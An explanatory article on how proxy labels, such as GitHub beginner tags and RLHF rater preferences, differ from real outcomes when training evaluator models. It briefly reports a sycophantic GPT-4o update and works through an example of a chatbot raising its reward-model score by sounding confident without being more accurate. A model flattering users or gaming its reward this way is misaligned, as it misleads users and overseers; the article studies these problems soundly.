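# Proxy labels and real outcomes in the data that trains AI evaluators

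## Labels, proxies and outcomes

In supervised machine learning, a developer trains a model on items, such as emails or chatbot replies, that are each paired with a *label*, the answer the model should learn to give for that item. Many of these models make judgements, such as which software tasks suit a beginner or how good a chatbot's reply is. The label for such a judgement often comes from a person who gave an opinion of the item before anyone had acted on it. The developer usually cares about a later outcome, such as whether the beginner finished the task or whether the reply helped. The opinion is a proxy for that outcome, and the two do not always agree.

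During training, a model predicts a label for each item. A formula called the loss function measures the mismatch between the prediction and the actual label, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. After many such steps, the predictions come close to the labels. The developer's reason for choosing the label plays no part in the calculation. If a hospital wants to find the patients in greatest need but labels each record with the cost of that patient's care, it gets a model that predicts cost. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists this substitution with several others: re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for job performance.

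### A task for a beginner

Open-source software is an example where both the opinion and the result leave a written record. Describing it requires five terms, four of which follow the glossary of GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code.

- An *issue* is a suggested improvement, a task or a question about a project.
- A *maintainer* is someone who manages the project and may sort its issues.
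- A *patch* is a change to the code, often one that repairs a fault.
- A *pull request* is a proposed change, which the project's collaborators accept or reject.
- To *merge* is to apply the proposed change to the project's own code.

When a maintainer reads a new issue and thinks a newcomer could handle it, they attach the tag "good first issue". (GitHub calls tags "labels", but "tag" is used here to distinguish them from the labels on training examples.) The tag is a prediction by someone who already knows the code. Every new repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history, comes with this tag, which according to GitHub's *Managing labels* indicates "a good issue for first-time contributors". The *Label reference* for GitHub's own documentation project presents the tag more openly as an opinion, describing tagged items as ones "we think are ideal for beginners".

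Later, a beginner may write a patch and open a pull request, a beginner may give up, or no beginner may try. The Carpentries' *Managing issues*, written for its maintainers, explains that merging a pull request automatically closes the issue if the description contains a phrase such as "fixes" with the issue's number. The project's history then links the issue to the person who solved it.

Suppose a developer wants a model to recommend issues to beginners. The *target outcome* is the real-world result the model's user cares about, in this case that a beginner resolves the issue. The maintainer's tag is a *proxy label* because it records something related to the target outcome but not identical to it. A record that a beginner's fix was merged is an *outcome label* because it records what happened after someone acted on the item. The model is an *evaluator model*, which is any model trained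 to judge items, including safety classifiers and language models that serve as graders. Training on tags produces a model of what maintainers would tag, while training on merged fixes produces a model of what beginners have managed to fix.

An outcome label can still be a proxy. Re-arrest is an outcome label because it happens after a court releases someone, but it is still a proxy for reoffending because some people reoffend without being arrested. A merged patch has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the maintainers may later find it faulty and revert it.

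Somebody also has to choose which outcome to target. *Issue labels*, a guide for maintainers from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, acknowledges that preparing a simple issue for a newcomer can take longer than fixing it. The guide says the purpose is to help newcomers learn the project and enjoy it enough to come back. The target outcome would then be the newcomer's second contribution, and an issue that a beginner solved but hated working on would count as a failure.

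The tag can also affect the result. GitHub told maintainers in an older help page that adding the tag could make the site more likely to show an issue to visitors. Tagged issues may therefore attract more beginners than untagged ones, so a higher rate of beginner fixes among them would not by itself prove that the maintainers had judged well.

### Ratings in the training of language models

Chatbots get much of their training from labels of the same kind, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt,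 and the researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. For each pair of responses, the loss was −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the response the contractor preferred, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The predicted probability that the contractor would prefer the first response is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if the first score is two points higher. In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

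This outline still holds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the three stages as the standard pipeline, but adds that companies running it in production rarely stop after one pass and keep revising the preference data and reward models. Some developers replace the human rater with a language model, which costs less per judgement but may introduce its own biases into the labels.

The label here is a preference between texts. For most users, the target outcome is some benefit from the answer, but the person who rates the answer is usually someone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the customers' prompts and had to infer from the text alone what each customer wanted. They describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*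 (2026), a statistical treatment, models the process as inferring a hidden reward from noisy preferences that may differ between people. Even if that inference were perfect, it would recover what raters value in a response when they read it, which does not establish whether the response then helped the user.

### Training an evaluator and testing it

Developers use labels in both training and testing, and the choice of label matters separately for each. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the labels. For testing, the developer holds back some labelled examples from training, runs the finished model on them and counts how often its answers match the labels. Using held-back examples reveals memorising, because a model that has only stored its training labels will do badly on new items.

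Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose preferences were used in training. The small drop is good evidence that the models had learned preferences the contractors shared. Both percentages measure agreement with contractors' preferences, so they don't show how often the preferred response served the customer.

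Suppose a model reproduces the maintainer's tag on 95 of 100 held-back issues, so it scores 95% when tested against the tags. If the tags match what beginners later did on only 60 of the 100 issues, the model matches what beginners did on between 55 and 65, depending on where its five disagreements with the tags fall. If the tags match on 98, the model matches on between 93 and 97. The test score is 95% in both cases. A larger test set with the same kind of label would measure that score more precisely, but it wouldn't show the developer which case holds.

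Guerdan and colleagues explain this by splitting model building into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer decides, often without noticing, what will count as the target outcome in the data. In the prediction step, the developer fits a model to that choice. Held-back examples can properly check only the prediction step, because the target outcome is missing from both the training data and the test data. Whether good performance on a proxy carries over to the target depends largely on whether the proxy's errors are random (label noise) or follow some feature of the items (label bias).

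Tests of fairness have the same problem. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews from résumés, uses it to filter job applicants, and checks that its scores satisfy a parity criterion across groups. The company measures parity with respect to the reviews, so if the reviews are skewed against one group, the model can pass the check and still reproduce that skew in hiring.

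Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", which they take from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. One imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what worries remain. For the beginner tag, the main one would be whether people who know a project well can tell what a newcomer will find hard. Improving the model would not address this. A developer could investigate it with even a small test set of outcome labels, while still training on tags.

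### Why developers use proxies

Google's introductory course on machine learning gives the standard advice to use a direct label, one identical to what the model should predict, if the data contain one. Often the data contain only a proxy. In the course's example, a company wants to send coupons to bicycle owners but only has records of who recently bought a bicycle. Some of those purchases were gifts, but a recent purchase is a fairly good proxy for ownership, and the company would be sensible to use it.

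Developers most commonly use proxy labels because they are easier to collect than outcomes. Contractors for InstructGPT ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. To measure outcomes instead, OpenAI would have had to follow up with the people who asked and work out how much of what happened next was due to the answer. A maintainer's tag requires no labeling work from the AI developer, because the maintainer has already applied it for other purposes.

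Real outcomes can also take a long time to arrive. A bank that screens payments for fraud may wait a long while to learn which payments were fraudulent, and it cannot suspend its monitoring until then. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes how automated signals, such as anomaly scores and rule-based flags, can fill the gap almost in real time, provided the operator periodically checks them against the true results, because their quality decays. *proxymate* (2026) presents software for checking proxy estimates, with checks designed around similar recurring problems: outcomes that take long to mature, restricted labels, and effects that are hard to detect. Rare outcomes add further work, since a developer may have to follow thousands of items to collect a handful of cases.

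Some outcomes cannot be observed. "Employee quality" has no agreed measurement, and the harm a piece of text causes depends on who uses it and for what. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much guesswork about how the text would eventually be used. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. These questions are easier to answer but measure harm less directly. In other cases, past decisions limit which outcomes can be observed. A court can observe re-arrest only among the defendants it released, and if no beginner attempted an issue, there is no evidence of whether one could have solved it.

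### Two things the gap is not

A model may fit its labels badly because it is too small, has too few examples or has memorised its training set. More data and better training help with all of these, but they do not bring the labels any closer to real outcomes. In the InstructGPT work, contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted their preferences 72.4% of the time, so a reward model was about as good a guide to a contractor's choice as another contractor. That leaves less room for a better fit than 72.4% alone suggests, and a better fit would not change how closely contractors' preferences match what benefits customers.

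The gap is also easy to confuse with Goodhart's law. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* credits the popular wording to Strathern (1997): "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, if a foundation paid projects for each beginner tag, maintainers would tag more freely and the tag would become less reliable. The gap exists even without such an incentive, because honest maintainers will still misjudge some issues. A model trained on their tags will repeat many of those mistakes.

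In the last stage of RLHF, the training algorithm optimises a proxy by searching for whatever the reward model scores highly. The penalty for drifting from the first-stage model partly serves to restrain that search. Lambert recounts a well-known failure in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. The training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. Expert testers had said that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Lambert concludes that optimising a proxy hard enough always breaks it. One episode is not enough evidence for "always", and this one involved a missing test as well as too much optimisation.

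This distinction affects what a developer should do. Optimising less strongly or collecting new ratings can limit the damage that Goodhart's law describes. Neither helps a classifier that only sorts issues into a reading list for newcomers, because nobody is optimising against its scores and the tags were a poor guide from the start.

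## When label errors mislead a model

A proxy label with many errors can still produce a useful model, while one with fewer errors can produce a model that rates worse items above better ones. The difference depends largely on whether the errors are label noise or label bias. To see why, let Y* be the target outcome, equal to 1 if things went well and 0 if they did not. Let Y be the proxy label, also 1 or 0, and let X be the features, meaning everything about an item that the model can use.

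### What training recovers

A model gives every item with the same features x the same probability q of having the label 1. If a share p of those items have that label, the usual loss for a yes-or-no label averages −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) over them. The slope of this loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore recovers P(Y=1 | X), the probability of the proxy label given the features.

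To connect this to the target outcome, let a(x) be the probability that a good item with features x gets the label 1, and b(x) the probability that a bad item with those features gets it. Then:

P(Y=1 | x) = b(x) + (a(x) − b(x)) × P(Y*=1 | x)

If a and b are the same for every item, and a is larger than b, the right-hand side increases linearly with P(Y*=1 | x). The items most likely to have the label are then also the most likely to turn out well, so a model trained on the proxy ranks them correctly.

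The probabilities will still be off. Suppose maintainers tag 90% of the issues a beginner could solve and 30% of those a beginner could not. An issue with a one-in-three chance of being solvable then has a 50% chance of being tagged. A developer who wants issues that are more likely solvable than not should set the threshold at 60%, because an issue with even odds of being solvable has a 60% chance of being tagged. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) describes it as well known that errors of this kind change only the threshold of the best classifier, and infers that the best estimate of the noisy probabilities also gives the best ranking on the true labels. Setting the threshold requires knowing both tagging rates, which generally cannot be worked out from the tags alone.

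When a and b vary between items, the guarantee no longer holds, but the ranking may still be correct. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the ranking stays correct under a broad range of errors that depend on both the item and the true answer. For example, mistakes on borderline items are often harmless. Suppose maintainers mislabel 40% of the issues that have a 50% chance of being solvable, 20% of those with a 70% chance and 5% of those with a 90% chance. The tag probabilities are then 50%, 62% and 86%, which is the right order.

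Statisticians often call all of these errors noise. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) compares noise models that range from a single flip rate for every label to rates that depend on the individual item. Here, "label noise" means only errors with constant a and b, and all other errors are called "label bias".

### Confident and hedged answers

An invented example shows how label bias can affect a reward model. Half of a chatbot's answers sound confident and half are hedged, and each kind is correct 60% of the time. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers whatever the tone. They also approve 70% of the confident wrong answers, but only 30% of the hedged wrong ones. Approval of confident answers is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82%, and approval of hedged answers is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. A model trained on these ratings will score confident answers higher,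 although both kinds are correct equally often.

Collecting more ratings does not close the gap in approval. With 100 ratings of each kind, the measured gap could fall anywhere from about 4 to 28 points by chance. With 10,000 of each, it would almost certainly fall between 14 and 18. The extra data only make the developer more confident in a difference in approval that does not reflect a difference in quality.

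The bias is large enough to reverse rankings. Hedged answers that were correct 85% of the time would get 81% approval, less than the 82% for confident answers that were correct 60% of the time. Confident answers that were always wrong would get 70%, more than the 66% for the hedged answers in the example. If a developer trained a chatbot against this reward model, the chatbot could raise its approval from 66% to 82% by dropping its hedges. To gain as much while still hedging, it would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to about 87%.

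If the raters have no such leaning and 10% of the labels flip at random, both kinds of answer get a good label 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time, so the model correctly scores them equally. The scores would still be equal if random flips were as frequent as the biased raters' errors, which affect 26% of the answers overall. Both kinds would then get a good label about 55% of the time.

Agreement between raters does not reveal the problem either. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether a measurement comes out consistently, from validity, whether it captures what it is meant to measure. Raters who all like a confident tone will agree more often because of it, so the agreement among OpenAI's contractors is evidence only of reliability.

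### Five sources of bias in a target variable

Labels can be wrong for reasons other than raters' tastes. Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of what they call target variable bias. Four of them arise only when the decision the model informs can change the outcome.

- *Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the target outcome and the proxy, as when managers' reviews underrate some good workers.
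- *Intervention effects* arise when past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. A school may want to know which students would fail without tutoring. If it tutored the weakest students in earlier years and many of them passed, a model trained on the results will treat students like them as safe.
- *Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for some decisions. A child welfare agency learns whether a case ends in foster care only if it investigates the case.
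- *Selection bias* arises when earlier decisions favoured some kinds of people, so that the outcome data over-represent some groups and under-represent others. Models of re-arrest perform worse for groups to which courts have historically denied bail.
- *Confounding bias* comes from information that affected both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the data. A doctor may choose a treatment after seeing a live test result that the model never receives. Treated and untreated patients then differ in ways that the model cannot adjust for.

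Annotators' ratings are among the simpler cases. A rater's verdict on a comment does not depend on what a moderator later does with it, so only outcome measurement error applies. Guerdan and colleagues leave generative models and reinforcement learning outside their framework, but the same reasoning applies to a single rating of a chatbot's answer. Merged fixes are different because the beginner tag can itself draw newcomers to an issue. A developer who replaces opinions with outcomes may therefore reduce the measurement error but introduce the other four problems.

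### Health cost as a label for health need

The standard real-world example of label bias comes from American health care. Health systems run care-management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems buy a commercial algorithm to find the patients who need help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one in wide use. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs, and the health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

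The algorithm did not take race as an input. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for direct enrolment in the programme, and those above the 55th could enrol after a consultation with their doctor (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024, *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*). Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally sick, but the Black patients were considerably sicker and had more active chronic conditions. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm reproduced that difference.

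*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures measure how much help the bias diverted, not the effect of retraining the algorithm on another label. Obermeyer and colleagues examined that effect separately, and Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, report that switching from spending to a more direct measure of medical need improved both accuracy and equity.

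Testing the algorithm against its own label would not have exposed the problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same case, the cost predictions were equally good for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a label, which seems too pessimistic. Guerdan and colleagues recommend testing a model trained on one proxy against several others, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias through a comparison with chronic conditions, made separately for each race, although a check of whether sicker patients cost more on average could well have missed it.

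Choosing between available labels may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. The study reports that a sample of this size was enough for its method to identify the least biased label.

### Why more information can make a model worse

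Developers usually give a model every feature they have, on the theory that useful ones will help and useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this "kitchen sink" approach can fail when the label is biased. They compare a simple model, which predicts the proxy from features X, with a complex model, which also uses some further features Z. The change in mean squared error on the *target outcome* when the developer adds Z is:

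V − 2C

V is the extra variation in the proxy that Z explains, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the complex model's predictions and the target outcome among items with the same X. It is positive if the predictions move in the right direction when Z changes. If C is zero or negative, adding Z cannot help, and it does harm whenever it changes the predictions. Measured against the proxy, the change in error is −V, so the complex model always does at least as well as the model without Z.

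In the example of confident and hedged answers, a model that could not detect tone would predict 74% approval for every answer, 14 points above the true correctness rate of 60%. A model that detects tone predicts 82% for confident answers and 66% for hedged ones. This raises the average squared distance from the true rate by 0.0064, from 0.0196 to 0.0260. The increase equals V because tone is unrelated to correctness in the example, which makes C zero. Tone would be hard to leave out in practice, since a reward model's input is the whole text of an answer.

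When a single extra feature enters the model linearly, the developer should leave it out if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the target outcome in the other, or does not correlate with the target outcome at all. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests. That person has probably offended less and, if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, will probably offend less in future. A model that includes neighbourhood correctly predicts more future arrests for this person, but a court that reads the prediction as a forecast of crime will wrongly expect this person to offend more than the other.

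They also tried this on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. Both models predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and the complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who went on to offend, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simple model predicted the simulated offences better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The complex model did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data don't show which assumption is true, so the experiment supports caution about using neighbourhood data more than a rule against it.

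The health-cost data allow a firmer test because they include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 predictors and one on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, using the smaller model enrolled more of these patients and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version of the original records, made to protect patients' privacy, but the direction of the result is consistent.

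Smaller models are not always better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features generally help, in line with the usual advice, when the proxy differs from the target outcome only by independent random noise.

### A causal account of biased labels

A developer can use the kitchen-sink result to tell when a feature does harm, but only with some idea of how the labels came about. Mhasawade and colleagues approach this with causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one variable affects another. Illness leads to spending, so an arrow runs from illness, the target outcome, to spending, the proxy. Race also affects spending through access to care, and this separate route makes the label biased. When the target outcome causes the proxy, they test whether group membership gives any further information about the proxy once the target outcome is known. If it does not, they call the proxy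 unbiased, even if it is very noisy.

Some proxies come before the target outcome and help to cause it. For example, a newcomer's first merged fix may encourage a second contribution. The test is then reversed, and the proxy is unbiased if group membership gives no further information about the target outcome once the proxy is known. First fixes would fail this test if, after a first merged fix, newcomers in one group were less likely to contribute again than those in another.

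The graphs help to show what an audit against a proxy can establish. Mhasawade and colleagues use a standard of fairness called sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group. If illness causes the proxy and the proxy is unbiased, a model that fails this standard on the proxy must also fail it on illness. Passing is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real disparity. If the proxy is biased, then under some further assumptions, which the paper does not fully work out, a model that passes on the proxy must be unfair on illness.

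Simulations supported this analysis. In one, the researchers generated 10,000 cases with a known target outcome, two unbiased proxies and one biased proxy, and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the biased proxy met the fairness standard on its own label but failed it on the target outcome and both unbiased proxies. The failure was smaller on the noisier unbiased proxy, so an auditor with only that proxy might have underestimated the failure.

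Mhasawade and colleagues returned to the health-cost data and trained a model on cost without race. At the 55th percentile of the score, White patients cost more than Black patients, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Someone who believed cost was a good label might try to correct the difference in spending by adding race as a feature. When the researchers did this, spending at that score became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions widened.

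This account depends on at least one unbiased proxy, and the researchers do not know whether anyone can detect a biased label without one. They assume that chronic conditions are such a proxy. But patients usually need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so poor access to care may also hide illness from the records. If it does, the true gap in need is wider than the one they measured.

### How designers choose a target

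If a biased label can pass the usual tests, much depends on who picks it. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment on this choice with 48 students who had some training in machine learning. The students imagined working for a university that needed a model to find classmates whose mental health or studies had suffered during the pandemic. They could build the label from any one or two of ten survey answers, which gave 55 options. The software trained a model on each option they tried and showed the model's sensitivity, the share of the labelled students that it found.

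Each student completed two tasks with two of four versions of the software. One version made no recommendations, and the others ranked the options by relevance to the goal, by the model's performance, or by both. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of the survey answers with the wording of the goal. Students who saw no relevance scores chose labels that models predicted better but that were less relevant to the goal, by more than one standard deviation on average. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant labels and drift towards ones that models predicted better, which Guo and colleagues call "performance bias". In every condition the students described their final choice as "moderately relevant", so those who drifted furthest did not seem to notice that their labels had become less relevant.

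The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers selected survey answers for which relevance and performance conflicted, and they graded the choices with the same relevance score that some students had seen on screen. When they regraded the choices using the students' own judgements of relevance, the pattern remained, but the differences were smaller and one was only weakly significant. Professionals who know their field may also be less influenced by a high performance score than students are.

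Published work on clinical tools suggests that professionals are also pressured by the data they already have. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten papers from 2023 and 2024 that presented decision-support models built on the text of medical records. In three of the papers, the label did not match the clinical goal.

- One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's priority criteria, but trained on past decisions that had not always followed those criteria.
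- Another wanted to catch depression that doctors were missing in cancer patients. Its labels recorded only the cases that doctors had diagnosed.
- The third wanted to recommend the best treatment for lower back pain. It had records of the treatments to which patients were referred, and no follow-up data on whether those treatments worked.

All three teams discussed the mismatch in their papers. They either judged that better labels would take too much time or money, or could not obtain them. They continued with goals that the data could support, such as saving staff time or testing whether clinical notes improve predictions. Ten papers from one area of medicine cannot show how common such mismatches are. Kernahan and colleagues also relied on what the papers disclosed, so they may have missed mismatches in the other seven.

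These projects may still have been worth publishing, but their summaries left out the limitation. The abstract of the back-pain paper refers to "suggesting optimal treatments" for individual patients, although the model learned only which treatments patients were referred to. The depression paper describes its model as identifying patients at risk of depression. A hospital that relied on this description might use the model to look for patients with undiagnosed depression, whom the training data labelled as not depressed.

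## Beginner tags and who resolves the issue

There is often a record of who later fixed an issue with a beginner tag, so researchers can check the maintainer's forecast against it. The back-pain researchers had no comparable record of whether past treatments had worked.

### How often newcomers resolve tagged issues

Tan, Zhou and Sun (2020) examined 9,368 tagged issues from 816 popular projects and surveyed newcomers and project members by email for *A First Look at Good First Issues on GitHub*. Newcomers had not solved "almost half" of the tagged issues. The researchers identified problems including unsuitable tags and newcomers' uneven skills.

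A more exact figure from this study, 40.9%, appears with two opposite meanings in a later paper, *Recommending Good First Issues in GitHub OSS Projects* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2022). In the main text it is the share of tagged issues that newcomers did not solve, and in a footnote it is the share that they did solve. The first meaning fits "almost half" better, because if newcomers had solved only 40.9%, they would have left more than half unsolved.

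In *An Initial Exploration of the “Good First Issue” Label for Newcomer Developers*, Alderliesten and Zaidman (2021) traced 858 tagged issues by hand, taking at most 30 from each project. New contributors had completed 279 (32.5%), and existing contributors had completed 340 (39.6%). They found no pull request for the other 239, in some cases because nobody had done the work yet. Newcomers therefore completed 45% of the issues that had a pull request.

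More recent data give a lower share. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 of the most popular GitHub projects from July 2021 to June 2025. Newcomers opened a pull request for 891 of the 3,300 tagged issues, or 27.0%, and the yearly rate stayed between 25% and 29%. Maintainers merged 53% of the newcomers' 1,117 pull requests. If each merged pull request dealt with one issue, newcomers resolved at most about 18% of the tagged issues.

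These percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different counting rules. Xiao and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues still counted someone with two earlier commits (saved changes to the code) as a newcomer. Alderliesten and Zaidman counted only people who were new to the project. Hoshikawa and colleagues counted an issue as soon as a newcomer submitted a fix, even if the maintainers rejected it. But in all three studies, a large share of the tagged issues did not go to newcomers.

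The tagged tasks also differ from the work newcomers choose. Alderliesten and Zaidman found that bug fixes made up 29.2% of tagged tasks but 21.3% of first contributions, while documentation made up 18.5% of tagged tasks and 35.1% of first contributions. In their survey, however, 37% of answers favoured bug fixes for a first contribution and 20% favoured documentation. Only 22 developers responded, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that asking newcomers what they want would not reliably show what they do.

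### Tagged and untagged issues compared

A beginner tag can be a useful forecast even if it is wrong most of the time, as long as newcomers resolve a larger share of tagged issues than of untagged ones. Xiao and colleagues compared the two groups in the 100 projects with the most tagged issues, drawn from a pool of established projects in eight common programming languages. They kept the 53,510 issues closed by a commit or pull request in a way that showed who had resolved them.

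Xiao and colleagues define a newcomer as someone who has made no more than *k* commits to the project, not counting the ones that resolved the issue. With *k* = 0, newcomers resolved 5,448 of the issues, and with *k* = 4 they resolved 8,702. They leave the choice of *k* to each project, because a single accepted commit to the Linux kernel may indicate considerable skill, while small contributions to other projects are much easier. The table below gives the counts for *k* = 0, with the row for untagged issues calculated by subtraction.

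| | Resolved by a newcomer | Resolved by someone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner tag | 1,376 | 5,106 | 6,482 |
| No beginner tag | 4,072 | 42,956 | 47,028 |
| All issues | 5,448 | 48,062 | 53,510 |

Newcomers resolved 21.2% of the tagged issues and 8.7% of the untagged ones, so a tagged issue was about two and a half times as likely to be resolved by a newcomer. But only about 25% of the issues that newcomers resolved had the tag. A model trained on these tags, with untagged issues as the negative examples, would learn to classify the other 4,072 as unsuitable for newcomers.

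Some other tags were almost as informative about who resolved an issue. Newcomers resolved 19.7% of issues with a documentation tag and 18.9% of those maintainers had marked as medium difficulty, although one issue can carry several of these tags. They resolved only 3.0% of the issues marked as difficult or important.

The beginner tag itself draws newcomers, and a "difficult" tag may put them off, so none of this is a clean test of the maintainers' judgement. Maintainers could run a cleaner test by recording their forecasts privately and comparing them with what happened. Even then, the labels would be selective, because issues that no newcomer tried would have no label.

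### Issues that veterans resolve first

Some issues suit newcomers but go to experienced contributors, who notice them earlier and work faster. Xiao and colleagues looked for evidence of this in issues resolved within two hours, assuming that most were easy. Newcomers resolved 20 of the 1,733 such issues that experienced contributors had reported, or 1.2%, whereas they resolved 5.5% of all issues that experienced contributors reported. In 61% of the quick cases the reporter also fixed the issue, compared with 34% overall.

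Issues that are fixed quickly are not necessarily easy. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a two-hour fix may have depended on knowledge that only a veteran had. The figures still support their main point that newcomers have little chance at issues that are resolved this quickly.

An outcome label of this kind therefore records whether a newcomer fixed the issue before anyone else did. An issue that a newcomer could have fixed still gets the label 0 if someone else fixes it first. The probability that a suitable issue gets the label 1, written earlier as *a*(*x*), is lower when a veteran reported the issue. This is label bias, and a model trained on such labels will tend to underrate those issues. Veterans may also report harder issues on average, and the data do not separate the two effects.

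### Training on tags and training on fixes

Two research groups built recommenders at about the same time but chose different labels. Huang, Wang and colleagues predicted the beginner tag itself in *Characterizing and Predicting Good First Issues* (2021). They collected 74,780 issues from ten projects and treated the 1,657 with a beginner tag as positive examples and the rest as negative.

A missing tag is weak evidence that an issue is unsuitable for beginners, because maintainers tag few issues and sometimes stop tagging altogether. Hoshikawa and colleagues found that the average share of issues with a beginner tag fell from 0.91% before January 2024 to 0.63% afterwards. The Godot game engine project added no beginner tags for 17 months, during which it also changed its contribution guidelines to limit spam. Huang and colleagues discarded issues closed before a project's earliest tagged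 issue or created after its latest one, but this would not remove issues from a gap between tagged ones.

They report a median AUC of 0.88 across the projects. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is useful when positive examples are rare, because a model cannot do well by rejecting everything. In the table above, a model that predicted "not a newcomer" for every issue would be right 90% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5.

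The 0.88 may be somewhat too high. Huang and colleagues used only the comments written before the tag for tagged issues, but all the comments for untagged ones, so a model could learn to recognise tagged issues partly by their truncated discussions. Some features also came from the code that eventually fixed the issue, which does not exist yet when a newcomer is looking for an issue to work on.

Xiao and colleagues trained their recommender, RecGFI, to predict whether a newcomer had resolved the issue. They took more care over timing, using GitHub's event records to reconstruct each issue as it stood when it was first reported and just before work seemed to begin. They treated the start of work as the first time a maintainer assigned the issue to someone or a pull request referred to it. If neither had happened, they used the moment before the issue closed. This keeps out later information,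 such as a comment thanking a newcomer for the fix.

RecGFI combines many small decision trees and uses the issue's text and tags, the experience of the people involved, the discussion and the project's history. With *k* = 0, its AUC was 0.792 for predictions made when the issue was reported and 0.845 for those made just before work began. Other values of *k* up to 4 changed these figures by less than 0.01. Training on older issues and testing on the latest 10% gave AUCs of 0.780 and 0.815. On projects that were not in the training data, the AUCs dropped to 0.687 and 0.789.

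The beginner tag used alone as a score would have an AUC of about 0.57 on the counts in the table, if ties count as half. RecGFI therefore outperforms the tag by a large margin, but its scores cannot be compared with the 0.88 that Huang and colleagues report, because the two models predict different labels.

RecGFI's score also depends heavily on information other than what the issue asks for. At the time an issue is reported, a version that used only facts about the project scored 0.756, one that used only facts about the reporter scored 0.717, and one that used only the title and description scored 0.619. Facts about the project help predict which projects newcomers will contribute to, but they are the same for all of a project's issues at a given moment, so they cannot help a newcomer choose between issues within a project.

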